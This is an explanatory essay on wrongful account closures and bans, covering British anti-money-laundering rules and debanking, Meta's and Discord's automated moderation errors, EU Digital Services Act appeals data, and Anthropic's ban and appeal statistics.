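Banks also monitor accounts for signs of money laundering, such as repeated cash deposits, money that leaves as soon as it arrives, or transfers to countries with weak controls. Much of the monitoring software uses fixed rules, though some banks use machine learning. An analyst reviews each alert and closes most of them. The rest go to a senior officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the authorities (the National Crime Agency in Britain).

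The legal standard for a report is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), England's Court of Appeal defined suspicion as a possibility that is "more than fanciful". Staff who fail to report a suspicion can go to prison, and the law protects those who make a mistaken report in good faith. A bank therefore risks a great deal by missing a launderer and very little by reporting an honest customer.

If the bank suspects that the money in a payment is criminal, it needs the agency's consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend that. During this time the customer may be unable to pay rent or wages. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff commit the offence of tipping off if they reveal that the bank has made a report and this is likely to prejudice an investigation.

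So the bank can't just call the customer and explain its concerns. Jayesh Shah, a businessman, sued HSBC for more than $300 million in claimed losses after it delayed several transfers. The High Court ruled for HSBC in 2012 because the bank's staff had genuinely suspected money laundering, and the court did not need to find that the suspicion was correct. It also accepted that a bank may withhold information if disclosing it could amount to tipping off.

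### How many reports lead anywhere

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports prompted follow-up from law enforcement. The group wanted lighter reporting duties, so a low figure helped its case. But Europol, the European Union's police agency, also found a low share in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017). Authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006.

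Neither percentage measures how accurate the reports are, because police may ignore a correct report for lack of staff, or find it years later when they search the database for a name, and an investigation can also clear the person. The figures do show that banks seldom hear what became of a money laundering report, so they can't learn from their mistakes the way card issuers can. A card issuer can count many of its false positives because cardholders confirm their payments.

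### Who loses an account

Banks can also drop a customer altogether. Firms reported dropping 453,230 customers mainly because of financial crime in 2024/25, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. That was ten times the 45,091 reported for 2016/17.

This number counts only the customer relationships that ended mainly because of financial crime. The FCA says it doesn't routinely collect the total number of closures. Reports often misdescribe the number. For example, *De-banking continues to rise in the UK*, by the law firm Gherson, calls it the number of bank accounts closed in 2025 and says that most closures were for financial crime.

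It also doesn't show how many customers had done anything wrong. GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high* quotes a think-tank researcher who says nobody believes that so many people are financial criminals, and a spokesman for the banks' trade body who says banks close accounts only after "extensive review and investigation". Both may be right, since a bank can investigate at length and still have only a suspicion.

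Customers whose ordinary finances resemble money laundering are the most exposed. A recent migrant may have no British address history and send money home every month. A charity may collect cash and pay for aid in a war zone. A takeaway or car wash deposits a lot of cash, as launderers do, and criminals often choose such businesses as fronts for that reason. In each case the data are accurate but are weak evidence of laundering, so the customer needs a way to explain. The national total isn't broken down by group, so it can't be used to work out how much more often these customers lose accounts.

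The FCA's 2024 update, *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures*, drew on the experience of consumer groups and charities. Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures* lists "non-specific financial crime concerns" among the reasons it found for closures and refusals, along with difficulties for vulnerable customers. An earlier FCA review looked at basic accounts, which exist for people who don't qualify for a standard one. The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report* says banks in the central range declined up to 35.7% of applications for these accounts in a year. Some of those applications must have been fraudulent, but a high refusal rate is worrying for an account meant as a last resort.

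### Britain's 2026 rules on closing accounts

Until this year, a British bank could generally close an account with two months' notice and no explanation. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* changed that for contracts made on or after 28 April 2026.

| Situation | Minimum notice | Must the bank give reasons? |
|---|---|---|
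| Open-ended contract made before 28 April 2026 | Two months | No |
| Open-ended contract made since then | 90 days | Yes, detailed and specific |
| Newer contract; customer abused staff or gave false information to get the account | None, but the bank must write without delay | Yes, detailed and specific |
| Newer contract; suspected serious crime, failed identity checks, immigration law or an official order | None | No |

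The bank's letter must also explain how to complain, including any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Most people opened their accounts before April, so for now the longer notice doesn't help them. The rules apply only when a bank ends a contract, so a bank that freezes an account without ending the contract doesn't have to send this notice.

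The last row of the table covers many of the people wrongly suspected of crime. An early draft let banks skip the notice only if they reasonably believed someone had used the account for serious crime. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says firms found this too hard to meet, and the government lowered the test to "reasonable grounds to suspect". Failed identity checks need no suspicion, and they are a particular risk for migrants and others with few documents. If the rules conflict with another legal duty, the other duty prevails.

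Vague unease about a charity's transfers may lead a bank to drop the charity, but under this wording it shouldn't count as reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime. Without such grounds, the bank must give a newer customer 90 days' notice and a proper explanation. However, the bank itself judges whether it has those grounds, and the customer may not know it has done so. The minister who presented the rules to the House of Lords said that closures are generally commercial decisions, according to Westminster Brief's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). A bank can therefore drop a small customer because investigating would cost more than the account earns, provided it gives that reason.

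### The case for secrecy

A launderer who learns of a report can move the money, destroy records or leave the country. If banks gave detailed reasons, criminals would also learn which patterns to avoid and might identify the employee who raised the alarm. These serious objections to openness apply much less to card fraud, where the bank wants the real cardholder to know as soon as possible.

A strong argument against silence during a long freeze is that the freeze itself already alerts the account's owner. Silence leaves innocent customers unsure what to send the bank, even though guilty ones can guess the reason for the freeze. The argument isn't decisive, because banks also freeze accounts over hacking or missing paperwork, so even a launderer can't be sure.

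The new British rules make that uncertainty harder to preserve. When banks didn't have to explain any closure, a launderer learned nothing from not being given a reason. Now a customer with a newer account who loses it without notice can infer that one of the exceptions applies. Some doubt remains because the exceptions cover failed identity checks as well as suspected crime, but this means banks can also withhold reasons from people who only lacked a document.

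A bank that must keep a report secret can still ask the customer ordinary questions, such as requesting the invoice behind a large deposit, without revealing that it has reported anyone. This is close to a step-up check, and it would work well for the cash business and the charity if the bank asked before freezing the account. It works badly if the customer has to guess what the bank wants or if nobody at the bank reads the reply.

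The ombudsman can also test the bank's reasons, accepting evidence in confidence and deciding whether the bank treated the customer fairly. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports about 4,000 complaints to the ombudsman in a year about closed or refused accounts, far fewer than the 453,230 ended relationships. Customers can also request the data a bank holds on them, as Gherson advises, but data protection law lets the bank withhold material that would prejudice the detection of crime. A customer who is given no reasons and not told of the right to complain has to find the ombudsman without help.

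## Wrongful account bans at Meta and Discord

People who lose a Facebook or Instagram account have less recourse than British bank customers, who can complain to a free ombudsman if they lose an account. Meta, which owns both platforms, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions, but the Board can't take appeals from people whose accounts Meta has disabled. It first ruled on a permanent ban in June 2026, and only because Meta had referred the case.

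Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Board member McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Most are probably fake, since Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those accounts belonged to real people, but if one in 10,000 did, Meta would have wrongly acted against 110,000 people in three months.

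### Two routes to a permanent ban

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways Meta bans people. Meta can give strikes for ordinary violations, and these expire after a year. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes bring restrictions, and Meta disables the account when strikes reach a certain number, with a separate threshold for severe strikes. For violations it considers "egregious", such as child sexual exploitation or credible death threats, Meta can disable the account after a single post, which the Board calls "one and done".

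A mistaken flag does far more damage on the "one and done" route, where the user loses everything at once without warning. Meta does have a reason to act fast. If leaving a child abuser active does nine times as much harm as banning an innocent user, acting minimizes expected harm once the probability of guilt reaches 10%. At that threshold, however, a flagged user is nine times as likely to be innocent as guilty. The severity of the suspected crime can therefore justify suspending an account quickly, but it is a poor reason to make the ban final before anyone has checked.

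One ban can also disable a user's other accounts. In the case before the Board, Meta disabled other accounts linked to the same user, including two used to attack the same journalist. Disabling linked accounts makes sense when someone sends threats, but if the original flag is wrong, an innocent person loses all of them. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), Meta banned the tech writer M.G. Siegler three times, and he lost access to WhatsApp, which much of Europe relies on for work and childcare. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), a user describes losing a 15-year-old Instagram account and a Threads account together after copyright complaints.

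Some people opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes live support, but still got no useful help. Others told the Board that Meta had disabled their new account too, because it forbids banned users from opening new ones.

### False accusations of child exploitation

In 2025, Instagram and Facebook banned waves of users, apparently without justification. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes people whom Meta falsely accused of child exploitation. They lost photos and business data, and some feared a visit from the police. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied that the problem was widespread. The entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage, so its "thousands" is a rough figure. It doesn't necessarily contradict Meta, since a few thousand mistakes would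 affect a tiny share of the company's users.

The accusations continued in 2026. *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency* quotes a public relations professional whom Meta banned over an accusation of child exploitation without citing any content. The account had posted nothing for weeks. Another user, Manomi Jayakody, reported facing the same accusation and said Meta did not identify any post or action behind it.

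People who don't know what triggered their ban can't tell which mistake they need to correct. A model might have misread a family photo, or a stranger might have posted something illegal from a stolen account. Hackers had seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, before Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, Meta identified the content correctly but held the wrong person responsible. In that case, login records might have helped Rodney, but better image recognition would not have.

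Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. According to The Next Web, nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. The OECD entry also describes Meta overturning bans after media contact. These reversals suggest that Meta could recognise the mistakes once somebody reviewed the cases properly. They aren't evidence of how common such mistakes are, because reporters choose the most convincing cases.

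Victims of real abuse can also depend on contacts inside the company. The journalist in the Board's case got the threats against her removed only by complaining to Meta employees she knew.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), updated in March, announced a gradual move to more advanced AI systems. Meta said it would switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system had consistently beaten its existing methods in tests. In one test, on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A few months later Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some who worked on content enforcement.

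In July, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts gave the New York Times much smaller figures: the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. That sounds like good news for legitimate users, but it depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a batch of posts contains 1,000 violations. Human staff catch 800 of them and wrongly remove 200 legitimate posts. If "mistakes" includes missed violations, an AI system could match both of Roberts's figures as follows:

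| | Human staff | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 |
| Legitimate posts wrongly removed | 200 | 228 |
| All mistakes | 400 | 348 |

The system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but wrongly removes 14% more legitimate posts. If "mistakes" means only wrong removals, they fall from 200 to 174 instead. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes twice as many decisions will also make 74% more mistakes in total.

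To interpret the figures, an outsider would need Meta's definition of a mistake, the number of decisions, and confirmation that the AI and the staff judged the same cases. It would also help to know who decided the right answers and whether the results hold for account bans as well as posts.

Roberts added that Meta's older AI tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This is a fair defence of the new tools, but it makes comparing them with human staff odd, because users banned by the older tools would want to know how the new tools compare with the older ones.

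Meta's regular quality data don't fill the gap. Social Media Today reported that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. But Meta said only that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram may have been wrong.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the number of false positives more than doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025. As Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains, this number counts pieces of content, so it can't show how many people wrongly lost an account.

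### Who decides an appeal

Meta says people still make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement", but many users describe something different. On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto found that Meta had shut down her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts, including one for her dog. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which retells Canadian news reports, Meta told Ault only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She appealed, but within minutes Meta closed the case and barred her from appealing again, and she could reach only chatbots.

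Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, waited a week. Meta had accused her of fraud and deception and refused her appeal and any further review.

A person may have rejected Ault's appeal even though the refusal came within minutes, since a reviewer working through a queue can reject a case in seconds. But her case had no later stage for a person to decide. Unless someone at Meta closed it in those few minutes, the company's statement doesn't describe what happened to her. Perhaps "final decision" covers only appeals that pass an automated first check. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how many account appeals people read, how long they spend on each, and how many bans they reverse.

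More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals and better explanations of bans. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the New York Times article, notes that the group behind the petition also offers account recovery services. The petition shows strong demand for human review, but it doesn't show how many bans were wrongful.

Making accounts easier to recover is risky because a careless process can let a thief take over an account, and the thief's posts may then get the real owner banned. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. An appeal therefore has to establish who the user is as well as whether the ban was right.

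### The Oversight Board and the missing middle penalty

The account in the Board's case belonged to a man with more than 70,000 followers, who had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the permanent ban because the images were credible threats to her life. Since this user had broken the rules, his case doesn't show how often Meta bans innocent people. For evidence of wrongful bans, the Board relied on more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who didn't understand their ban or thought it was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of child exploitation. The commenters chose to write in, and the Board calls their experiences anecdotal.

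The Board's analysis of Meta's penalties was stronger. Before the ban, Meta had restricted the man's account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. He could still publish ordinary posts, which is where he had made the threats. Meta suspends Facebook accounts for repeated violations but told the Board that it doesn't suspend Instagram accounts. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so losing the feature doesn't affect many people. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period. For egregious violations with mitigating circumstances, it suggested a long but temporary suspension.

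The cost formula helps show what a middle penalty would do. Keep the earlier costs of 100 for banning a legitimate user and 50 for ignoring a violator, and suppose that a suspension does 10 units of harm to a legitimate user and cuts the violator's harm to 15. If *p* is the probability of a violation, the expected harm of a suspension is

(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × 15 = 10 + 5*p*.

A suspension has less expected harm than either doing nothing or a ban when *p* is between about 22% and 86%. Without suspensions, Meta should ban anyone above 67% and leave everyone else alone. Suspensions therefore spare people between 67% and 86% a permanent ban. But Meta would also suspend people between 22% and 67%, so more legitimate users would face a penalty, though a much milder one.

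Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* reports that staff at Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, had also found their three-strikes policy disproportionate, because it counted minor and major violations the same, and bad at changing users' behaviour. Discord moved to graduated warnings.

The Board also said that all platforms should tell users which rule they broke and whether automation played a part, and that banned users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal. Meta's own rules were hard to follow, as one page put a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten. The Board said users should be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with labels such as satire or news reporting. It also warned that an appeal is useless if the company only runs the same information through the same automated process.

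The Board asked companies to prioritize "edge cases" for human review, especially for "one and done" bans. This leaves open who decides what an edge case is. If companies choose cases by the model's confidence, someone whom the model confidently but wrongly flags will never reach a reviewer. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues propose a better criterion in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*. They want a person to review every permanent ban of an established, human-run account, with temporary restrictions in the meantime if necessary. They would exclude mass-produced accounts, because one person with a script can create hundreds a second and no review team could keep up. Account age isn't perfect proof of a real user, but it doesn't depend on the judgement being appealed.

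LatestLY (2026) reported that Meta said it would evaluate the decision before responding formally. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, but it expects to make some in future account cases.

### Discord's 8,400 wrongful bans

Between May and early July 2026, Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images. News coverage focused on chessboards and screenshots of Minecraft inventories, but Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's technology chief, said that such grid-like images caused only about 200 of the bans, all in one weekend, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. Other harmless images caused the rest.

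Discord was scanning for copies of known harmful material, such as images of child abuse. Scanning software of this kind turns each image into a short fingerprint and compares it with a database. It accepts close matches as well as exact ones so that it can still detect an image that has been resized or compressed, but this means an unrelated image can match by accident.

According to Discord's statement, which the forum user donn reproduced in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a match should only pause the user's uploads while an employee reviews the image. A bug caused bans instead, and it kept them in place after employees had reviewed and cleared the accounts.

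According to Discord, the reviewers did their job, but the software didn't apply their decisions. If that is accurate, more reviewers would not have prevented any of these bans, and some reports got the cause wrong. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images*, for example, lists "a bug bypassing human review" among the causes.

Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* points out that 8,000 accounts is very few for a platform with more than 200 million monthly users. The false positive rate is therefore low, but the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged accounts that were flagged wrongly, also depends on how many accounts Discord flagged correctly in the same period.

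### Errors with a common cause

Discord's wrongful bans were unusually easy to undo because a single bug caused them all. It banned accounts that an employee had cleared. Once Discord's engineers understood the bug, they could search for accounts that had been cleared but were still banned, and lift all the bans together without waiting for anyone to appeal. Reviewing 8,400 appeals one at a time, at ten minutes each, would take 1,400 hours. Running the same search every night from May could have exposed the bug after the first few cases.

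Scattered errors can't be found and reversed all at once. Reviewers have to check login records to identify a hacked account and look again at a photo to see that it was misread, so no single search would find both. Restoring everyone banned for child exploitation in a given month would bring back real abusers. Discord could safely reverse its bans in bulk because its staff had already separated the innocent accounts from the guilty ones.

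A bulk reversal can miss people. Discord said it had restored everyone, but a note users attached to its post disputed this, according to Windows Central. If the note is right, Discord's search may have missed some accounts, or Discord may have banned them for another reason. Pinterest blamed a wave of mistaken bans on an "internal error" but said only that it had reinstated "many" of the accounts, according to *Pinterest response mass account bans outrage*.

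Individual appeals are a slow way to discover a common cause, because each reviewer sees only one case. TechIssuesToday reported that an earlier Discord fault began when an announcement in the game Marvel Rivals set off Discord's child safety filters. Someone comparing 50 of those appeals would notice the announcement, but a reviewer with one would see only an odd mistake. A platform that reverses a ban should therefore also search for other accounts with the same trigger. If it rejects appeals automatically, it may never find the first mistake that would prompt this search.

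In autumn 2026, Meta restricted the accounts of the American protest coalition No Kings, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Because billions of people use those systems, the errors probably affect less prominent users too, and those users will stay restricted if Meta corrects the errors only for accounts that attract attention.

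## What appeals reveal under the EU's Digital Services Act

After Meta rejected Jasmine Ault's appeal in Toronto, she could reach only chatbots. A Facebook user in the European Union has more options. The 2022 *Digital Services Act* requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions, consider complaints about them, and cooperate with an independent body if the user still disagrees.

Platforms have reversed 30% of the decisions that users contested under the EU's Digital Services Act, and one independent body disagreed with 59% of those it could examine. Neither figure measures the share of all decisions that are wrong, which could be far lower or somewhat higher.

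### Three ways to challenge a decision

The first step is a statement of reasons. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision. The one-line notice that Ault received would hardly meet this requirement. Platforms must also explain less visible penalties, such as showing a post to fewer people, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

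The Commission also collects these statements in a public database, which *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes as a system of automated transparency. Outsiders can use it to count how many posts a platform removed and under which rules, but not to check whether a removal was right, because each entry is the platform's own account of what it did.

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. According to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows it was unjustified. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". But the original decision can be fully automated, and the Act doesn't say how long an employee must spend on a complaint, so human involvement as slight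 as Michigan's might technically satisfy the rule.

A user's last option short of court is an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith. According to Courthouse News, platforms that repeatedly refuse to provide evidence could attract the attention of national regulators and the Commission.

Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Very few disputes go on to the independent bodies, which reviewed just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These rulings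 are not binding, so a platform can still refuse to restore an account, although the Commission describes the result as "restoring content and accounts".

### EU rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to banks and welfare offices as well as platforms. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under those two exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

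Michigan's automated fraud findings are the sort of decision this article restricts. It is less clear whether the article covers account bans. Someone who earns a living through Instagram can easily argue that a ban has serious effects, but Ault would have a harder time arguing this about her dog's account.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it left the article's structure alone. A Council note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also kept the prohibition.

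The Council's drafts loosened the contract exception. A platform might argue that it needs automatic bans to enforce its terms of service, which are a contract. A user can currently answer that automation isn't necessary if a person could have made the decision. The May draft, Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would remove that argument by letting a company automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The user could still ask for a human to review the decision, but only after the ban.

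None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament should have its position in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

### What Appeals Centre Europe found

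Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin dispute body certified by Ireland's media regulator, handles complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff told Tech Policy Press in *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* that they judge each case by the platform's own policies, while taking human rights standards into account.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report*. It asks the platform for the relevant content and waits up to 30 days for it. If the platform doesn't send it, the Centre can issue a default decision, and the user wins without anyone examining the case. Of the Centre's 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average, 7,378 (72%) were defaults.

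| What the user contested | Disputes in scope | Defaults | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Over 5,000 | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left online | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| All, including a few other disputes | About 12,400 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

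Nearly three quarters of the reviewed cases behind the 59% figure came from people or groups who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. In those cases, an overturned decision means the platform had been too lenient, not that it had wrongly punished a user. For users who thought they had been wrongly punished, the corresponding figures are 52% for removed content and 35% for suspended accounts.

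The removals include some clear mistakes. In December 2025 a Czech photographer contested the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The Centre reviewed more removals for nudity than for any other subject, and it overturned 111 of those 229 decisions. It overturned a larger share of decisions about restricted goods and services (65 of 100) and a slightly smaller share about hate speech (35 of 77).

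The overturn rate is much higher if defaults count as overturned decisions. Users won 88% of all the Centre's decisions in 2025/26. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) puts the rate for the Centre's first months at more than three quarters, a figure that probably includes defaults.

### Almost no evidence about suspended accounts

The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in mid-2025, and they soon became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, but well over half were out of scope or lacked necessary information. The Centre doesn't take cases about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. These exclusions rule out many of the people who have the most trouble with Meta, including those it falsely accused of child exploitation and those it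 banned after a hacker used their accounts.

Even users with eligible disputes rarely got a real review. Meta sent the Centre the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. If a disputed post is still online, the Centre can open the link and judge it without the platform's help. When an account is suspended, only the platform still has the evidence, so suspended users, who have the most to lose, depend on the company they are complaining about to provide it.

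A review can change the outcome when the platform sends the Centre the disputed content. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech and sent the Centre the post two months after the user complained. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike. In another case, the Centre agreed with TikTok's decision to suspend a Dutch user for praising someone who threw a brick into an apartment.

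The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, but this rate can't be applied to the thousands it never saw. The wrongful share of all decided cases could be anywhere from about 1%, if every unseen suspension was justified, to about 98%, if none was. Platforms also chose which evidence to send. The 35% is too low if they were more willing to send it when the violation was obvious, but it may be too high if they mostly sent it for users who had posted one borderline item.

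### The platforms' side

Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, although users had supplied the details that both sides had agreed were sufficient. At other times they sent only the user's short profile biography, which was little use. Some also argued that a suspension for repeatedly sharing violating content falls outside the Act's rules on dispute bodies, which the Centre says is incorrect.

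Platforms have a better argument about the evidence. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but platforms said they had suspended most of these accounts for breaking account policies. A platform may ban someone because of a login pattern or a link to another banned account, so no single post explains the decision. Disclosing that evidence could also expose other users' data or help people who run fake accounts. But the user still needs someone independent to check it, and a certified body could do that in confidence, as Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can with a bank's evidence.

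Cooperation has improved in some cases. Dawn reported in 2025 that the Centre had singled out YouTube for failing to cooperate. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and sent its first pieces of content. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are also working on common standards, which could specify what a platform must send when it has suspended an account for reasons other than a post.

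### Who pays the dispute bodies

Critics have two opposite worries about how the dispute bodies get their money. The first is that Appeals Centre Europe might favour Meta. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes in *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta funds.

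The second worry is that dispute bodies might favour users. Users pay little or nothing, while a platform that loses must cover the body's fees. If the platform wins, the user normally owes it nothing. Users can also choose among the certified bodies, so a body that charges for each dispute could attract more business by siding with users. To guard against this, the Act limits a body's fees to its costs and forbids it to link its members' pay to the outcome.

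The Centre's results don't clearly support either suspicion. Of the removals it reviewed, it overturned 55% of Facebook's, 47% of Instagram's and 49% of TikTok's, so it doesn't seem to go easier on Meta. It also sided with the platform on nearly half of those removals and about two thirds of the suspensions it reviewed. But the kinds of cases may have differed between platforms. A fairer test would give the same cases to several dispute bodies without telling them one another's answers.

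Cost could become a more serious objection if more people used the system. At a hypothetical €100 per decision, the Centre's 10,285 decisions would cost about €1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. If 1% of the 165 million internal complaints had gone to a dispute body, the cost would have been €165 million. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts could also file disputes in bulk. But platforms could avoid many of these costs by correcting clear mistakes at the complaint stage.

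### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses, so it depends heavily on who appeals. Let *e* be the share of a platform's penalties that are wrong, and suppose that wrongly punished users are *k* times as likely to appeal as rightly punished ones. If reviewers make no mistakes, the overturn rate is

*ek*/(*ek* + 1 − *e*).

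Very different platforms could all report about the 30% that the Commission found:

| Share of penalties that are wrong | How likely wrongly punished users are to appeal, compared with others | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 times as likely | 30% |
| 4% | 10 times as likely | 29% |
| 30% | Equally likely | 30% |
| 46% | Half as likely | 30% |

Innocent people may appeal less often than violators, as in the last row. A professional spammer may use a script to appeal every ban, while an ordinary user who gets a vague notice may give up.

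Campaign groups can raise the success rate of appeals by choosing strong cases. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought over 1,000 of the disputes about posts left online that the Centre reviewed, and it agreed with them 68% of the time. Their work helps find posts that a platform missed, but it doesn't show how the platform handles a typical report.

The outcome of an appeal also depends on the reviewer. Two careful people can disagree about whether a photograph is artistic or a joke is hateful, so an overturned decision wasn't necessarily a mistake. The Centre may also have to uphold a decision that many people would consider wrong, because it applies the platform's own rules even if they are unfair, although its attention to human rights gives it some room to disagree. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own rules rather than the law.

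Platforms can also change their overturn rates without moderating more or less accurately. A company that automatically rejects nearly every complaint will have a low rate, and one that restores accounts generously will have a high one. Regulators who treat a low rate as proof of good moderation would therefore reward companies for ignoring complaints.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes enough worldwide totals to show how much an overturn rate leaves out. Its separate *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai service. It explains that Anthropic detects violations with image matching, as Discord does, and with classifiers, which are versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular kinds of misuse.

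In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table adds figures for earlier half-years from Anthropic's updates of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
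| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.37% of all bans. Calling either figure the error rate would be misleading, because the first covers only people who appealed and the second assumes that every ban without a successful appeal was correct. Under that assumption, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million.

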